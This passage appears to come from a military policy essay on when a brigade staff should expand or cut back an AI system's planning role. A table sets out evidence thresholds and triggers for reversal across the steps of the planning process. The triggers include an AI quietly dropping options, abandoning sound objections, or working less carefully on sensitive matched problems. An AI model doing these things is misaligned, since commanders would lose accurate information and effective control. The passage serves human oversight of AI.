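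A staff should usually be slower to promote an AI than to demote it, because leaving a bad AI in a large role may get people killed, while keeping a good one in a small role for too long wastes some staff hours. One spelling mistake in 300 annexes is no reason to demote an AI, but if a published order contains even one swapped map line, the staff should suspend the AI's permission to publish until they find the cause.

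Demoting an AI works only if officers can take the work back. The students whose software did more recovered more slowly when it failed, and a headquarters that has abolished its logistics posts may be unable to recover at all. An army should therefore keep those posts until the AI has held its larger role for some time, including in exercises where trainers make it fail without warning.

The table applies these conditions to a brigade, using illustrative thresholds. The executive officer can cancel any instruction from an AI supervisor. For every promotion, the AI must also work equally carefully on matched problems that differ only in how sensitive their subject is. Every promotion lapses when the model, its tools or its surroundings change.

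| Planning step | Evidence for moving from assistant to functional expert | Evidence for moving from functional expert to supervisor | What should reverse the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | In 300 old orders, it misses no task or restriction in its field that officers found | Over many exercises, its timelines leave battalions as much time as the executive officer's do | A missed restriction reaches a warning order |
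| Mission analysis | Its estimates are as accurate as the section's, and it reports old or missing data without a prompt | Staffs that it directs find more planted errors than staffs under an executive officer | It treats an old report as current, or officers cannot explain its estimate at the map |
| Course of action development | Judges who do not know the source rate its options as highly as officers' options, and opposing teams defeat them no more often | Staffs that it directs produce better plans than other staffs, including in unfamiliar scenarios | Its options become minor variations on one idea, or officers stop proposing their own |
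| Course of action analysis | Playing the enemy, it finds weaknesses that experienced officers confirm | Wargames that it runs predict the results of field exercises better than those officers run | It repeats the same enemy moves, or drops a sound objection because an officer disagrees |
| Course of action comparison | Its rankings agree with the results of opposed exercises, and it shows how they depend on the commander's priorities | Staffs whose comparisons it runs recommend winning plans more often | It drops a workable option without telling the staff, or its ranking changes when the facts have not |
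| Course of action approval | It traces every disputed figure in its field to a source and states what it does not know | It may run the briefing if commanders then understand the plan better, but no evidence lets it approve the plan | The commander cannot explain the choice without it |
| Orders production | In 300 annexes, officers find no error that could endanger soldiers | Under its direction, fewer contradictions reach the battalions, and it stops publishing whenever an officer tells it to | A dangerous error appears in a published order, or a late change bypasses the responsible officer |
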